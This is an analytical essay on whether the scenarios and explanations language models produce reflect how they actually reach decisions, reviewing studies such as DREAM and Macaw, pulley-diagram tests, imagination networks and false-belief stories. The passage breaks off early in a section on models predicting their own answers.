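# Whether the scenarios a language model imagines reflect how it decides

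## What it would mean for an imagined scenario to be a model's mental model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People often ask such programs to judge whether something a person did was wrong, or to choose what to do about it. When asked, the model can also describe what the people in the situation want or feel, which norm applies, and what will probably happen next. Together, these descriptions make up a small imagined scenario. Psychologists call the picture that a person forms of a situation and reasons with a "mental model". It is an open question whether a language model's scenario deserves the same name, because a model could write a sensible scenario that has nothing to do with how it decides.

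ETHICS, a collection of short situations with moral labels, labels the sentence "I laid the baby on the floor" as "not wrong". In *DREAM*, Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2021) gave the sentence to a question-answering model called Macaw, which chose "wrong". They then added a description of the scene, in which the narrator is calm and wants to get a newborn to sleep, the relevant norm is that one should take care of one's baby, and afterwards the baby cries and the narrator worries. Macaw still chose "wrong" with this description.

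The description came from a second model, which Gu and colleagues trained to write such descriptions and which shares its name, DREAM, with their paper. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the description and Macaw's verdict that Macaw had pictured a parent settling a newborn and disapproved anyway. Even if Macaw had written the description, that conclusion could still be wrong, though the mistake would be harder to spot. To see why, one needs a rough idea of what happens between the question and the answer.

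### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of words or pieces of words. It represents each one as a long list of numbers, then updates the lists layer by layer, each time using the lists for other words. From the last layer, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. This whole computation is called a forward pass, and the numbers computed along the way are called activations. To write a sentence, the model runs a forward pass, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. A verdict of "wrong" therefore takes one or two passes, while a four-sentence scenario takes dozens, each of which also processes the words written so far.

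A model's activations can carry information that no sentence of the input states. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) uses a story in which Janet buys a toy top for Jack. When the story continues "she gave it to him", Jack has the top and Janet no longer does, although the text never says so. Keeping track of such facts would help a model predict the rest of the story. This gives some reason to expect an internal situation representation, though the expectation still needs checking. The term means information about the situation that the activations carry, whether or not the model ever puts it into words.

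Researchers check it with an activation probe. They run the unchanged language model on many texts for which they already know some fact, and train a small classifier to recover that fact from the activations alone. For the baby sentence, they might train the classifier on a few thousand situations in which the actor's motive is plainly caring or plainly hostile, then apply it to Macaw's activations for that sentence. Andreas stresses that the classifier has to be very simple, because a powerful one could work out the motive itself, and the researcher would then be studying the classifier instead of the language model. If the probe succeeds on new situations, the motive is decodable.

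A model may not use information that can be decoded from its activations. A researcher can test this with an intervention. She changes the activations to encode a hostile motive instead of a caring one, or edits the text, and checks whether the verdict changes as her hypothesis predicts. If it does, the model used the information. Gu and colleagues use "probing" to mean asking Macaw questions in English. In this report, such a question is an elicitation question, and "probe" always means the classifier.

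### What psychologists mean by a mental model

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who divided reasoning into three steps in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). A person translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into outside events, for instance by building a bridge or noticing that a prediction came true. Machines do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations so that its output followed the height of the tide. Craik counted as a model any physical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. An organism that carries such a model in its head can try out several actions there and choose the best before acting.

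A mental model's structure must therefore correspond to what it represents, and the organism must reach its conclusion by running the model. A description that fits the facts but that the organism doesn't run fails the second requirement.

Two books titled *Mental Models* appeared in 1983, and Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note that they differ in scope. Philip Johnson-Laird's is a general treatment, while the volume that Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited collects studies of particular subjects such as heat, electricity and falling objects. Johnson-Laird's theory is closer to the case of the baby because it began as an account of how people understand discourse. It holds that a reader builds a small model of the situation the text describes. The model is iconic, meaning that its parts and their relations mirror those of the situation as far as possible. In *Reasoning about possibilities*,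 Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024) write such models out in words for their readers' convenience but add that the real ones are "hardly made out of words". So even a person's honest description of what she is picturing would be a report on her mental model, and it could be wrong.

The evidence for these models comes from the conclusions people draw, not from such reports. Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe a puzzle with two alternatives, only one of which is true: either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or else Mark is at the window looking into the garden. Told that Jane is kneeling by the fire, most people wrongly conclude that she must be watching television. If the alternative about Mark is true, the one about Jane is false, and she can be kneeling by the fire without watching television. The theory predicts this error because it holds that people at first represent only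 what is the case in each possibility and leave out what is not. When they learn that Jane is kneeling by the fire, they therefore consider only the possibility in which she is also watching television.

Research in Gentner's tradition does begin by asking people questions. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, defines a mental model as a representation of some domain or situation that supports understanding, reasoning and prediction. She insists that people reason with their models, which are "not merely a convenient way of talking". In her two best examples, researchers start from what people told an interviewer or wrote on a questionnaire, then look for firmer evidence.

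In the first, Willett Kempton interviewed people about home heating and found two models of how a thermostat works. Some people thought of it as a valve, like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Others thought, correctly for most household systems, that it sets a target temperature and the furnace runs at a constant rate until the house reaches it. Kempton then looked at thermostat records that another researcher had collected from households. Some families changed the setting twice a day, which fits the target model, and others moved it up and down constantly, which fits the valve model. This is decent evidence, but it matches two kinds of talk with two kinds of behaviour across a population and does not show that a given person who described the thermostat as a valve also adjusted it constantly.

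The second example closes that gap. Gentner and Gentner asked people how they thought of electric current. Some compared it to water in a pipe and others to a crowd moving through a hall. The water picture makes it easy to see what happens when one adds a battery (another pump), while the crowd picture makes it easy to see the effect of a resistor (another gate). If people reason with these pictures, each group should do better on the circuits its picture makes easier. The researchers designed problems to test this, and the picture each person described predicted their pattern of success and failure. Gentner says that asking people directly is not enough, because they often cannot articulate what they know.

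Research on mental models has also found that they are often wrong. Many college students, for example, believe that a ball whirled on a string will keep curving after its release. The accuracy of a description is therefore no evidence that it captures someone's mental model, and when a system has just given a wrong answer, accuracy may be evidence that it doesn't. Macaw answered incorrectly that it was wrong to lay the baby on the floor. If it based that answer on a picture of the scene, the picture may well have been inaccurate, with a careless narrator and an injured baby. DREAM's scenario describes the situation more accurately and, quite possibly for that reason, is a worse account of how Macaw reached its answer.

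People also hold several incompatible mental models at once. Novices may give unrelated explanations of why a towel dries in the sun and why a puddle evaporates, without noticing, because each question calls up a different model. Similarly, a language model may use different mental models when it judges an act and when it describes one.

### Five claims about one piece of text

Some notation makes the problem easier to state. Let S be the situation, Q the question that calls for a decision, h the activations that the model computes from the two, and A its answer:

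S + Q → h → A

To get a scenario, the user replaces Q with an elicitation question, such as "What is the narrator's motivation?" The model computes other activations, h′, and writes the text E:

S + elicitation question → h′ → E

The two lines usually describe separate runs. Both runs use the same network with the same learned settings, but nothing passes between them, so the model has no record of having computed h when it starts on E.

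Still, h and h′ may overlap. In most current chat models, the activations for a word depend only on that word and the ones before it. If the two prompts are identical through the end of S, the activations over "I laid the baby on the floor" are the same in both runs and diverge where the questions begin. Macaw has an older design in which every input word can influence every other, so changing the question can also alter the activations for "baby" and "floor". Even complete overlap over S is not conclusive, because two questions can draw on different parts of what the model computed about S.

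Someone who calls E the model's mental model could be making any of these claims:

1. Production: the model can write E when asked.
2. Match: the content of E is also encoded in h.
3. Use: the model uses that content in reaching A.
4. Common source: E and A come from the same internal state.
5. Uptake: once E is in the context, meaning the text the model reads before it answers, E becomes part of what produces the answer.

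In the actual experiment, DREAM wrote the text and Macaw gave the verdict, so the model that decided did not even produce the scenario. To see how the other claims can hold independently of one another, suppose that Macaw had written the scenario about the sleepy newborn itself and then, in a separate run, answered "not wrong". The text and the verdict would agree, and the text would seem to explain the verdict.

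They could agree even if h′ did not match h. In most stories where an adult lays a newborn down, the adult does it so the newborn will sleep. An elicitation question about motives could bring out that stock reason in h′ even if h contained nothing about motives. The verdict might rest on something much simpler, for example that sentences without a violent verb are mostly labeled "not wrong".

The model could also represent the motive in E without using it to reach its verdict. For example, a probe might find a caring motive in h, as E would lead one to expect, but the verdict might stay the same when a researcher changes the activations until the same probe detects a hostile motive.

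Suppose next that the verdict does flip. The motive is then both present and used, and E names it correctly. But E's account of the motive may have come from general knowledge about newborns, so that the text about sleep stays the same when the researcher makes the corresponding change in the other run. In that case E is right about the decision in the way a well-informed bystander could be, and DREAM could have written the same sentence about Macaw.

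The case most likely to mislead a researcher is one where the verdict and the imagined scenario have a common source, but the scenario's details don't match what that source encodes. The state h behind both outputs could encode only a vague approval of the scene. That would be enough to produce the verdict "not wrong" and give the text a friendly slant, with the model filling in the calm narrator and the sleepy newborn word by word as it writes. An experiment that changed the approval would change both outputs together, and so would seem to succeed. But h would not encode a newborn going to sleep, so anyone who took that detail as the reason for the verdict would be mistaken.

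A system might represent a situation and use that representation while being poor at describing it, as Gentner says people often are. Gu and colleagues state at the outset that they make no claims about how language models reason internally. They later observe that the scenarios Macaw wrote were mostly weak, and conclude that Macaw shows "no evidence" of internally comprehending the full situation. That conclusion is fair if taken literally, but the weak scenarios cannot support the further claim that Macaw had no internal picture.

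Uptake belongs to a different experiment, with a third line:

S + E + Q → h″ → A″

Here E is an input. Anyone could have written it, and if it changes the answer, that is a fact about what the model does with E in front of it, which leaves open how the model decided when E was not there. Nor does putting a text in the context guarantee uptake. Macaw had the scenario about the newborn and chose "wrong" anyway. (The unchanged verdict does not quite prove that the text had no effect either. It may have raised the probability of "not wrong" without raising it far enough.)

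### Behaviour or inner state

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief, so they would also disagree about how many of these claims must be true before we can say that the model thinks of the narrator as a caring parent.

Interpretationists hold that patterns of behaviour are enough for a system to have beliefs. Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of such a view, argued that a system has beliefs if others can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The patterns have to be real and extensive, but no separate inner state needs to correspond to each belief. Representationalists think this leaves out the most important part of having a belief. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes their position as the view that having a belief means having an internal state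 that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can cause things, and plays the right role in the system as a whole.

Friedman and Duede cite four conditions from Herrmann and Levinstein for a state to play the role of a belief. The state should be accurate where one would expect the system to be right. It should cohere with the system's other states, so that a model that represents the narrator as caring does not also represent her as wanting the baby hurt. It should be uniform, so here the same kind of state would also mark a caring motive in stories about nurses and neighbours. And the system should typically use the state to produce its output. Friedman and Duede report no consensus on whether language models have any states that qualify, and they note that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on the last condition unclear.

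The two camps would look for different evidence. An interpretationist would want many pairs of E and A, because she could learn almost nothing from one. She would vary the situation, so that the narrator lays the baby on a blanket, or on a building site, or lays it down to answer the phone. She would then check whether the scenarios and verdicts change together in a way that makes sense for someone who sees the scene as E describes it. If the model kept describing a loving parent but answering "wrong", she would have to find a further belief that reconciles the two, perhaps that floors are dangerous for babies however kind the parent, and then test for it. If no such belief fitted, she could say that there is no fact about how the model sees the scene.

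A representationalist would not accept E as evidence on its own, however large the sample. He would ask for a probe that finds the caring motive in h and an intervention showing that the verdict depends on it. If he got both, he would attribute the belief even to a model that could not write a scenario. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein consider this the easier approach with language models, because behavioural evidence is more limited for them than for humans, while researchers have complete access to the models' internals.

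Friedman and Duede doubt that the access helps that much. One of their objections is that a probe may not distinguish believing something from accepting it, in the sense of treating it as given for present purposes. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide action and stay more or less consistent with the agent's other commitments, so a probe that finds one could equally be finding the other. They differ in that belief changes with the evidence and acceptance with what is at stake. In the case of the baby, one could tell the model that a verdict of "wrong" will bring a social worker to the house, which is no evidence about the parent's motive. If the model then stops treating the motive as caring, it had accepted that the motive was caring without believing it. Friedman and Duede conclude that research should start from behaviour across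 many contexts. This does not make them interpretationists, since they think one can do most of this work while leaving open whether the model has beliefs.

For Andreas, whether an internal state counts as a model of a situation is a matter of degree that depends on what the state can do. Andreas compares three ways to model the solar system. A map shows a fixed arrangement of the planets. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, also shows where the planets will be later. A full physical simulation can show what would happen if somebody swapped Jupiter and Mars. In the case of the baby, a map would record who is on the floor, an orrery would predict the crying that comes next, and only something like the simulation would give the right result if the floor were an icy pavement. Andreas placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between the map and the orrery when they generate text in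 the ordinary way. Craik's definition requires more than a map because it includes trying out alternatives.

A model can behave well under ordinary conditions without having even a map. Quanta Magazine reports work by researchers at Harvard and MIT on a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When the researchers blocked one per cent of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. It had learned to give directions without learning a coherent picture of the street network. An interpretationist who had credited the model with knowing the map would have had to withdraw that claim, but she could have discovered her mistake from its wider behaviour, without examining its activations. This favours her method, provided she tests widely. It also shows that we learn little when a scenario and a verdict agree on a situation as ordinary as a baby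 on a floor.

Interpretationists and representationalists would still disagree about a model whose scenarios and verdicts shift together in every variation anyone has tried, even though interventions show that they come from separate internal states. The interpretationist would say that the model sees the situation as its scenarios describe it. The representationalist would say that it has learned two habits from the same text, and that the habits happen to agree. The difference would show if a developer trained the model further on moral verdicts alone. If the habits are separate, the model might still describe a calm parent and a sleepy newborn but judge the act by a new standard that the description does not mention.

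## Asking a model to describe the scene

Gu and colleagues believed they were the first to study whether language models build a coherent picture of a situation while answering questions about it. They asked a model called Macaw to describe the situation in each question. In 2021 Macaw was among the best question-answering models that researchers could download, and on some sets of questions it did about as well as GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size. Its developers had trained it on a broad mix of questions and answers and on science questions with explanations, but not specifically to describe scenes.

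### Four questions about one situation

For every situation, Gu and colleagues put the same four elicitation questions to Macaw:

- What was this person's motivation beforehand?
- How would this person feel afterwards?
- What is the most relevant social norm here?
- What is likely to happen next?

A program picked out the people in the situation. If it found several, Macaw answered the first two questions for each of them. If an answer was a single word, such as "greed", a template turned it into a sentence ("John's motivation is greed"). The answers together formed the stated scenario.

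The trained model, DREAM, writes the same four parts. Gu and colleagues started from T5, the network Macaw is also built on, at the same size of 11 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). They trained it on about 78,000 examples from three existing collections. Story Commonsense supplied crowdworkers' notes on what characters in short stories felt and wanted, and Social Chemistry supplied rules of thumb for everyday situations. The consequences came from Moral Stories, where each story includes a moral action, an immoral action and the consequence of each. Gu and colleagues used both actions from every story so that DREAM would learn to predict good outcomes for good actions and bad outcomes for bad ones, which they hoped would help with questions about the situation. So a bad consequence in one of DREAM's scenarios may reflect a moral judgement of the action, even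 though it is written as a prediction.

One of their examples comes from CODAH, a set of sentences to complete. The sentence begins "John wanted to address the elephant in the room, but Sally", and the correct ending is "had no interest in talking". The two models wrote these scenarios:

| Part of the scenario | Macaw | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Social norm | It's better to address problems when they are small. | You should always address the elephant in the room. |
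| Emotion | John's emotion is angry. | Sally's emotion is sad. |
| Motivation | John's motivation is to be liked. | Sally's motivation is to avoid it. |
| Likely consequence | John will address the elephant in the room. | prevented him from doing so. |

Macaw's scenario leaves out Sally, and its prediction doesn't account for the word "but". DREAM's scenario is clumsy but contains what a reader needs to finish the sentence.

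Gu and colleagues then paid crowdworkers to rate such scenarios, mixing Macaw's and DREAM's in random order. For each sentence, a worker judged whether it was true of the situation and whether it helped to pick out the correct answer. A "yes" earned one point and "a bit" earned half. The worker also judged how well the sentences fitted together, even if the picture they painted was wrong. Three workers rated each scenario, and Gu and colleagues averaged their scores. In the revised version of the paper, from 2022, Macaw's scenarios scored about 48 per cent for accuracy, 27 per cent for usefulness and 49 per cent for consistency. DREAM's scored about 69, 40 and 72 per cent. (The first version gave lower figures for both models, especially for Macaw, so the gap between them was wider.)

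### What the crowdworkers were judging

The crowdworkers saw the question with the correct answer marked, but not Macaw's answer. Their ratings therefore measure how accurate and self-consistent a scenario is, and how well it fits the correct answer. A scenario could get full marks on all three and still have nothing to do with Macaw's decision.

An example in the crowdworkers' instructions shows this. A landlord wants to replace some elderly tenants because they are feeble, and the correct verdict is "wrong". The scenario says that it is understandable to replace tenants when they are too old, that the landlord is sad, that the landlord's motivation is to make money, and that the landlord now has to look for healthy tenants. Gu and colleagues told the workers to rate all four sentences as useless because none suggests that the landlord is doing wrong. That rating is right for the question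 they asked. But if the model that wrote this scenario had also given the verdict "not wrong", the sentence calling the replacement understandable would be the best clue in the scenario to how the model had decided, and it would still be rated useless.

For the situation "I tried a shirt on, ripped it, and put it back on the rack", Macaw generated the norm "If it rips, it's too small", which is advice about sizes. If Macaw judged the act harmless, it might have done so because it read the story as being about a shirt that didn't fit. Gu and colleagues print the correct verdict, "wrong", but not Macaw's, so a reader can't tell whether Macaw's verdict was consistent with its odd norm.

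The scenario may also differ from what the model uses to decide, because both Macaw and DREAM built their scenarios from the situation alone, without the question that the scenario was later supposed to help answer. This hardly matters in ETHICS, where the question is always whether the act is wrong, but it does matter in other datasets. Given a story about a man walking to the cinema, DREAM generated the statement that he wanted to watch a film. This was true, but the question was how to continue the story, and the correct continuation was that he was on a date. In their analysis of DREAM's errors, Gu and colleagues put the share of true but unhelpful content at 25 per cent. If language models call up different mental models for different questions, as Gentner's novices did, a scenario written before the question is known could describe a mental model that the language model has but does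 not use for that question.

### From a weak scenario to a missing picture

Gu and colleagues called the first version of their paper *Uncovering Mental Models behind Language Models*. They admitted that their method was limited, but wrote that Macaw's answers could be seen as "materializing (part of) the model's internal picture". Because the picture those answers gave was poor, they concluded that Macaw was "not clearly envisioning" the situation internally.

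The revised version is titled *Improving Situational QA by First Elaborating the Situation*, where QA stands for question answering. It replaces the term "mental models" with "scene elaborations" and adds the disclaimer about internal reasoning. The crowdworkers' instructions still describe the sentences as showing what the computer is "thinking". The revised version also keeps the earlier inference from the low ratings, but weakens it to a finding of "no evidence" of comprehension.

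The figures in the first version suggest that Macaw's poor descriptions of situations were not concentrated where it also answered questions poorly, which makes that inference harder to accept. The figures cover ETHICS, a harder subset of ETHICS, CODAH, and Social IQA, a set of questions about social situations. The answer scores are for whole test sets, while the description ratings are for random samples of 100 questions.

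| Questions | Macaw's answers correct | Scenario accurate | Scenario consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 66% | 49% | 46% |
| ETHICS, hard subset | 64% | 43% | 45% |
| CODAH | 83% | 40% | 37% |
| Social IQA | 65% | 42% | 40% |

Macaw was most accurate on CODAH, the dataset for which it wrote its worst scenarios. Guessing would have been least successful there, because CODAH questions have four possible answers and ETHICS questions have two. The ratings are consistent with two explanations. Macaw may complete sentences by choosing the ending that sounds natural, without representing the situation. Or it may represent the situation adequately but be unable to describe it when asked about motives and norms.

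DREAM began as the same network as Macaw and became much better at describing scenes after training on those 78,000 examples. The examples may have taught it how people feel and what they disapprove of. Or T5 may have already learned much of this from its original training text, and the examples mainly taught DREAM what sort of answer to give to a question about a social norm. In that case, Macaw may have had the same knowledge and lacked only practice in giving such answers. I can't see how to tell from the quality of the descriptions which explanation is right.

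The reverse inference, from a good scenario to a good internal picture, is at least as weak. DREAM's training rewarded it for producing sentences like those crowdworkers had written about similar stories, and a model can learn to do that without deciding anything. It may also learn to produce each sentence independently of the others. For "I tossed a hair dryer into the swimming pool", DREAM described the narrator's emotion as careless and the motivation as being helpful. Each description could fit some story, but it is hard to think of a story that fits both. Gu and colleagues found at least one inconsistent sentence in 47 per cent of the DREAM scenarios they examined.

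So the ratings show how well a model can describe a situation. Whether high or low, they are little evidence of how Macaw represented the situation when it gave its answer. Testing that would require comparing Macaw's scenarios with its own verdicts. Gu and colleagues also gave DREAM's scenarios to Macaw before it answered, and its accuracy rose by a few points.

### Eggs, trees and flashlights

Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, applied a similar method to ordinary objects. Answers about objects are easier to check than answers about social situations because logic alone can show that some of them conflict. If a model says that an egg's shell surrounds the yolk and also that the yolk surrounds the shell, researchers can tell that at least one answer is wrong without asking a crowdworker.

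Gu and colleagues took 100 objects from children's books, school vocabulary lists and the web. Three crowdworkers sketched each one as a diagram of its parts, with arrows for the relations between them. For example, a tree's trunk is above its roots, and a flashlight's bulb requires its batteries. The researchers then added whatever followed logically from the sketches, including that the roots are below the trunk and the trunk is not below the roots. This gave them 11,720 statements, of which about 59 per cent were true. The crowdworkers contradicted one another on fewer than one per cent of the statements.

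GPT-3 and Macaw classified statements like these as true or false for every relation between every pair of parts. GPT-3's answers matched the crowdworkers' diagrams 54 per cent of the time, and Macaw's matched 59 per cent of the time. Always answering "true" would have done as well as Macaw.

Gu and colleagues measured consistency with four rules. Some relations, such as "next to", must hold in both directions, while others, such as "surrounds", can hold in only one. Opposites must agree, so if A is above B, then B is below A. Some relations also extend along a chain, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. GPT-3 broke the rules in 43 per cent of the cases where one applied to its answers, and Macaw did so in 19 per cent.

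Part of both models' inconsistency about eggs, and of Macaw's lower overall rate of contradiction, may come from how readily each model says "true". GPT-3 did so for 13 per cent of the statements and Macaw for 58 per cent. A respondent who answered "true" at random 58 per cent of the time would, after saying that A surrounds B, also say that B surrounds A about 58 per cent of the time. Macaw broke the rules for such one-way relations 65 per cent of the time. Its overall rate is low largely because of the carry-over rule, which accounts for three quarters of the occasions and which a respondent can never break by saying "true" to everything. GPT-3, which usually said "false", did badly on the rules that require a second "true", such as those for "next to" and for opposites. These comparisons are rough, because a model may favour "true" more for some relations than for others, but they suggest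 that some of the contradictions reflect a habit in answering true-or-false questions and have little to do with how the model represents an egg.

Gu and colleagues next tried to repair the answers. For each statement, they recorded the probability the model gave to "true" relative to "false". A separate program, called a constraint solver, then looked for the set of answers that best fit these probabilities while obeying all four rules. If Macaw gave a high probability to the shell surrounding the yolk and a lower one to the yolk surrounding the shell, the solver would tend to keep the first statement and drop the second, though it also had to take account of every other answer about the egg. This removed the contradictions by design, and it raised accuracy to 70 per cent for GPT-3 and 79 per cent for Macaw.

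The rise in accuracy is a reason to think the repaired picture is still the language model's own. The solver contained no facts about eggs or trees, only rules about words like "above", so whatever it got right about particular objects came from the model's probabilities. Macaw evidently had more information about how the objects fit together than its separate answers showed. The solver recovered some of it by giving more weight to the answers Macaw was more confident in and rejecting combinations that couldn't be true.

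The solver doesn't change the language model, so Macaw would give the same contradictory answers if someone asked it about the egg again. In Craik's sense, a system has a mental model only if it reaches its conclusions by running it, and Macaw never runs the repaired diagram. Gu and colleagues suggest combining a language model with a reasoning program. If such a system consulted the repaired diagram before acting, the diagram would be the system's mental model. But for predicting what Macaw will do by itself, the repaired diagram is less useful than the raw answers. Gu and colleagues imagine a machine that represents the yolk as surrounding the shell and so tries to scrape the yolk off into the pan. The raw answers might reveal that mistake, whereas the repair would tend to hide it. They did not test whether either the raw or the repaired answers predict how a model would fry an egg.

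### Working out the picture from choices

Psychologists usually supplement people's descriptions with problems on which people with different mental models should make different mistakes, as Gentner and Gentner did with electric circuits. *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) applies this method to language models with problems about pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study how people picture machinery.

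The mechanical advantage of a pulley system is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person needs half the force. Robertson and Wolff drew their systems in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code, and showed the models only the code. To find the advantage, a model had to work out from the code which rope ran over which pulley. Robertson and Wolff thought the models were unlikely to have practised this in training, but could not rule it out.

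In Robertson and Wolff's first experiment, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 pulley systems, five times each. The models were right between 23 and 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guesses within the true range of 1 to 5. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys and did not vary with the height of the ceiling or the thickness of the rope, which don't affect the advantage. Robertson and Wolff had given some systems extra pulleys that only changed the direction of the rope, so the number of pulleys was not a perfect guide to the advantage. After they controlled for this number and the other features of the diagram, the true advantage helped to predict the estimates of only one model, GPT-4o, so the models seemed mostly to be counting pulleys.

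The second experiment paired each working system with one that had the same numbers of pulleys and lines of code but had its parts scattered at random, so counting could not help the models decide which had the greater mechanical advantage. On average they picked the working system 81 per cent of the time. Their explanations were much worse than their choices. In a typical case, GPT-4 chose correctly but said that its chosen system had more pulleys and a longer path for the rope, when both systems had three pulleys and the length of the rope makes no difference.

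Something in GPT-4 could tell a working pulley system from a jumbled one, even though crowdworkers would probably have rated its explanation poorly by the method Gu and colleagues applied to Macaw. From such ratings, a reader might have inferred that GPT-4 had no internal representation of the pulleys. The explanation wasn't simply random, because the first experiment suggests that these models do rely on the number of pulleys, as GPT-4 said. But counting pulleys could not have led it to the right choice here unless it miscounted.

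Robertson and Wolff took the result to mean that the models had hidden knowledge of how the parts fitted together, which influenced their choices but didn't appear in their explanations. Their third experiment made this less likely. The faulty systems now looked properly connected, but pulling the rope passed no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the only models still available in the same versions, picked the working system 51 per cent of the time on average, which is about chance. When the researchers swapped the left and right positions of the two systems, success on a pair in one arrangement did not make success in the other more likely. The simplest explanation is that the models' choices in the second experiment reflected little more than how disordered the faulty systems looked. However, a change in the wording of the question weakens the comparison. The models now had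 to say which system would move the block with less force, an odd question because one of the systems doesn't move it at all.

The pulley experiments are better evidence about decisions than the DREAM ratings because they test the decisions themselves. They can also rule out an accurate internal picture of the rope's path, since a model that had one should have passed the third test, and these two failed it. But as Robertson and Wolff say, they cannot be certain from output alone whether, or how far, a model reasons with an internal picture. That would take research on the network's internal workings.

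### Asking how vivid a picture is

Ranjan and Odegaard (2025), in *Internal World Models as Imagination Networks in Cognitive Agents*, relied on even less output, a single number at a time. They used two questionnaires on which people rate how vividly they can imagine things such as a rising sun followed by a rainbow, or the appearance of a bonfire. More than 2,000 people in Florida and Poland had completed the first questionnaire, and about 550 in Florida and London had completed the second.

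Ranjan and Odegaard looked at which ratings went together. If people who saw the rainbow vividly also tended to see the sunrise vividly, beyond what their other ratings would predict, they linked the two items. They called the full set of links an imagination network. They reasoned that people's ratings draw on long-term memory of the world, so similar networks would indicate similar internal models. The human networks resembled one another and split into clusters, four to six on the first questionnaire. The networks from six versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models mostly had no separate clusters and bore little resemblance to the human ones. Ranjan and Odegaard concluded that the internal world models of people and language models are not alike.

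I doubt that the ratings can support this. To get a varied population out of each language model, the researchers gave it 200 invented personalities and combined each with five instructions about imagination. Four described a person with no mental imagery, weak imagery, ordinary imagery, or images almost as vivid as sight, and the fifth left imagery out. On a scale from 32 to 160, the models' average total was 43 with the no-imagery instruction and 141 with the most vivid one, so much of the variation in the ratings came from an instruction that raises or lowers every item at once. That alone would tend to make all the items move together instead of forming clusters. The missing clusters may therefore reflect how the researchers made their population more than what Gemma has learned about sunrises.

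It is also unclear what a model's rating means. When a woman in Florida rates her rainbow as a 4, she is reporting on an experience, however imperfectly. The language models had to reply with only a rating. Nobody has shown that they formed anything like an image first, and the ratings include no description to compare with a decision. Even for people, the network shows which ratings go together across hundreds of respondents, not what any one of them pictures. Ranjan and Odegaard seem to have become more cautious. In July 2026 they retitled the paper and removed the claim about world models from both the title and the abstract.

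### How newer models do

Macaw, GPT-3 and the versions of GPT-4 that failed with the pulleys are now outdated. The leading models of 2026 probably describe a torn shirt or an egg better than Macaw did, but there seems to be no published repeat of the DREAM ratings with such a model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Much more accurate scenarios would be no better as evidence of how a model decides, and might be worse. Macaw's scenarios were often wrong in peculiar ways, and if the same peculiar mistake had also appeared in its verdict, that would have suggested the two were connected. A correct scenario will look much like the one any other competent model, or a person, would write. Researchers who study good models therefore need situations hard enough to bring out mistakes.

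Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested language models with a short story about wine. David puts the wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. Psychologists use stories like this to test whether a child understands that David will look in the garage, and most work on language models has tested for the same understanding. Rivière and colleagues also tested the basic facts of the story: where the wine was at the start and at the end, who put it in the garage, and who moved it. They gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as one beginning "The person who moved the wine", and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong ending, rather than asking for a description.

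They studied two families of openly available models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published copies saved at many points during training. The largest OLMo 2 model they tested, with 13 billion parameters, did best on questions about David's beliefs. During training, it generally learned to identify where the wine was, and that Marta had moved it, before it got better at those questions. One would expect this order if the model uses the facts of the scene to work out what David believes.

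Other results don't fit that account well. When asked who had first put the wine in the garage, the model favoured Marta throughout its training. When completing the sentence "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the garage, although Marta had just taken the wine out of it. The model was more prone to this mistake in stories where David had missed the move, as if it were attributing his false belief to her. It could report where the wine was and often what David believed about it, but it was unreliable about who had done what, which is what makes David's belief differ from Marta's.

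These models are small by 2026 standards, and Rivière and colleagues ran these particular checks on versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A newer chat model may well get everything right about David and Marta. The pattern is still a reason to be wary of scenarios that are only partly correct. If David had hidden the wine in the garage to keep it from his guests, a model with this bias could describe the hiding place and the motive correctly and then blame Marta.

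## Comparing imagined cases and stated reasons with actual choices

The ratings of Macaw's scenarios did not show whether its descriptions agreed with its own verdicts. Other researchers have since made similar comparisons with newer models by asking a model what it would do in a hypothetical case, or why it made a choice, and checking the reply against its actual choices.

Psychologists had already compared people's stated reasons with their actual choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

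Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice from common beliefs about why people choose things, without having observed how they made it. In support, they found that outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed much the same influences as participants reported. A report based on common beliefs can still be right, since those beliefs often are. But it is not evidence of privileged access, which is knowledge about oneself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data could not infer.

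### Predicting one's own answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, similarly compared language models with outsiders. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and recorded how it continued, say with "Fuji". In a separate run, they asked the same model what the second character of its response would be if it received this prompt; here, the right answer would be "u". They asked for a property of the response because a model could supply the response itself just by completing the sentence. They also asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

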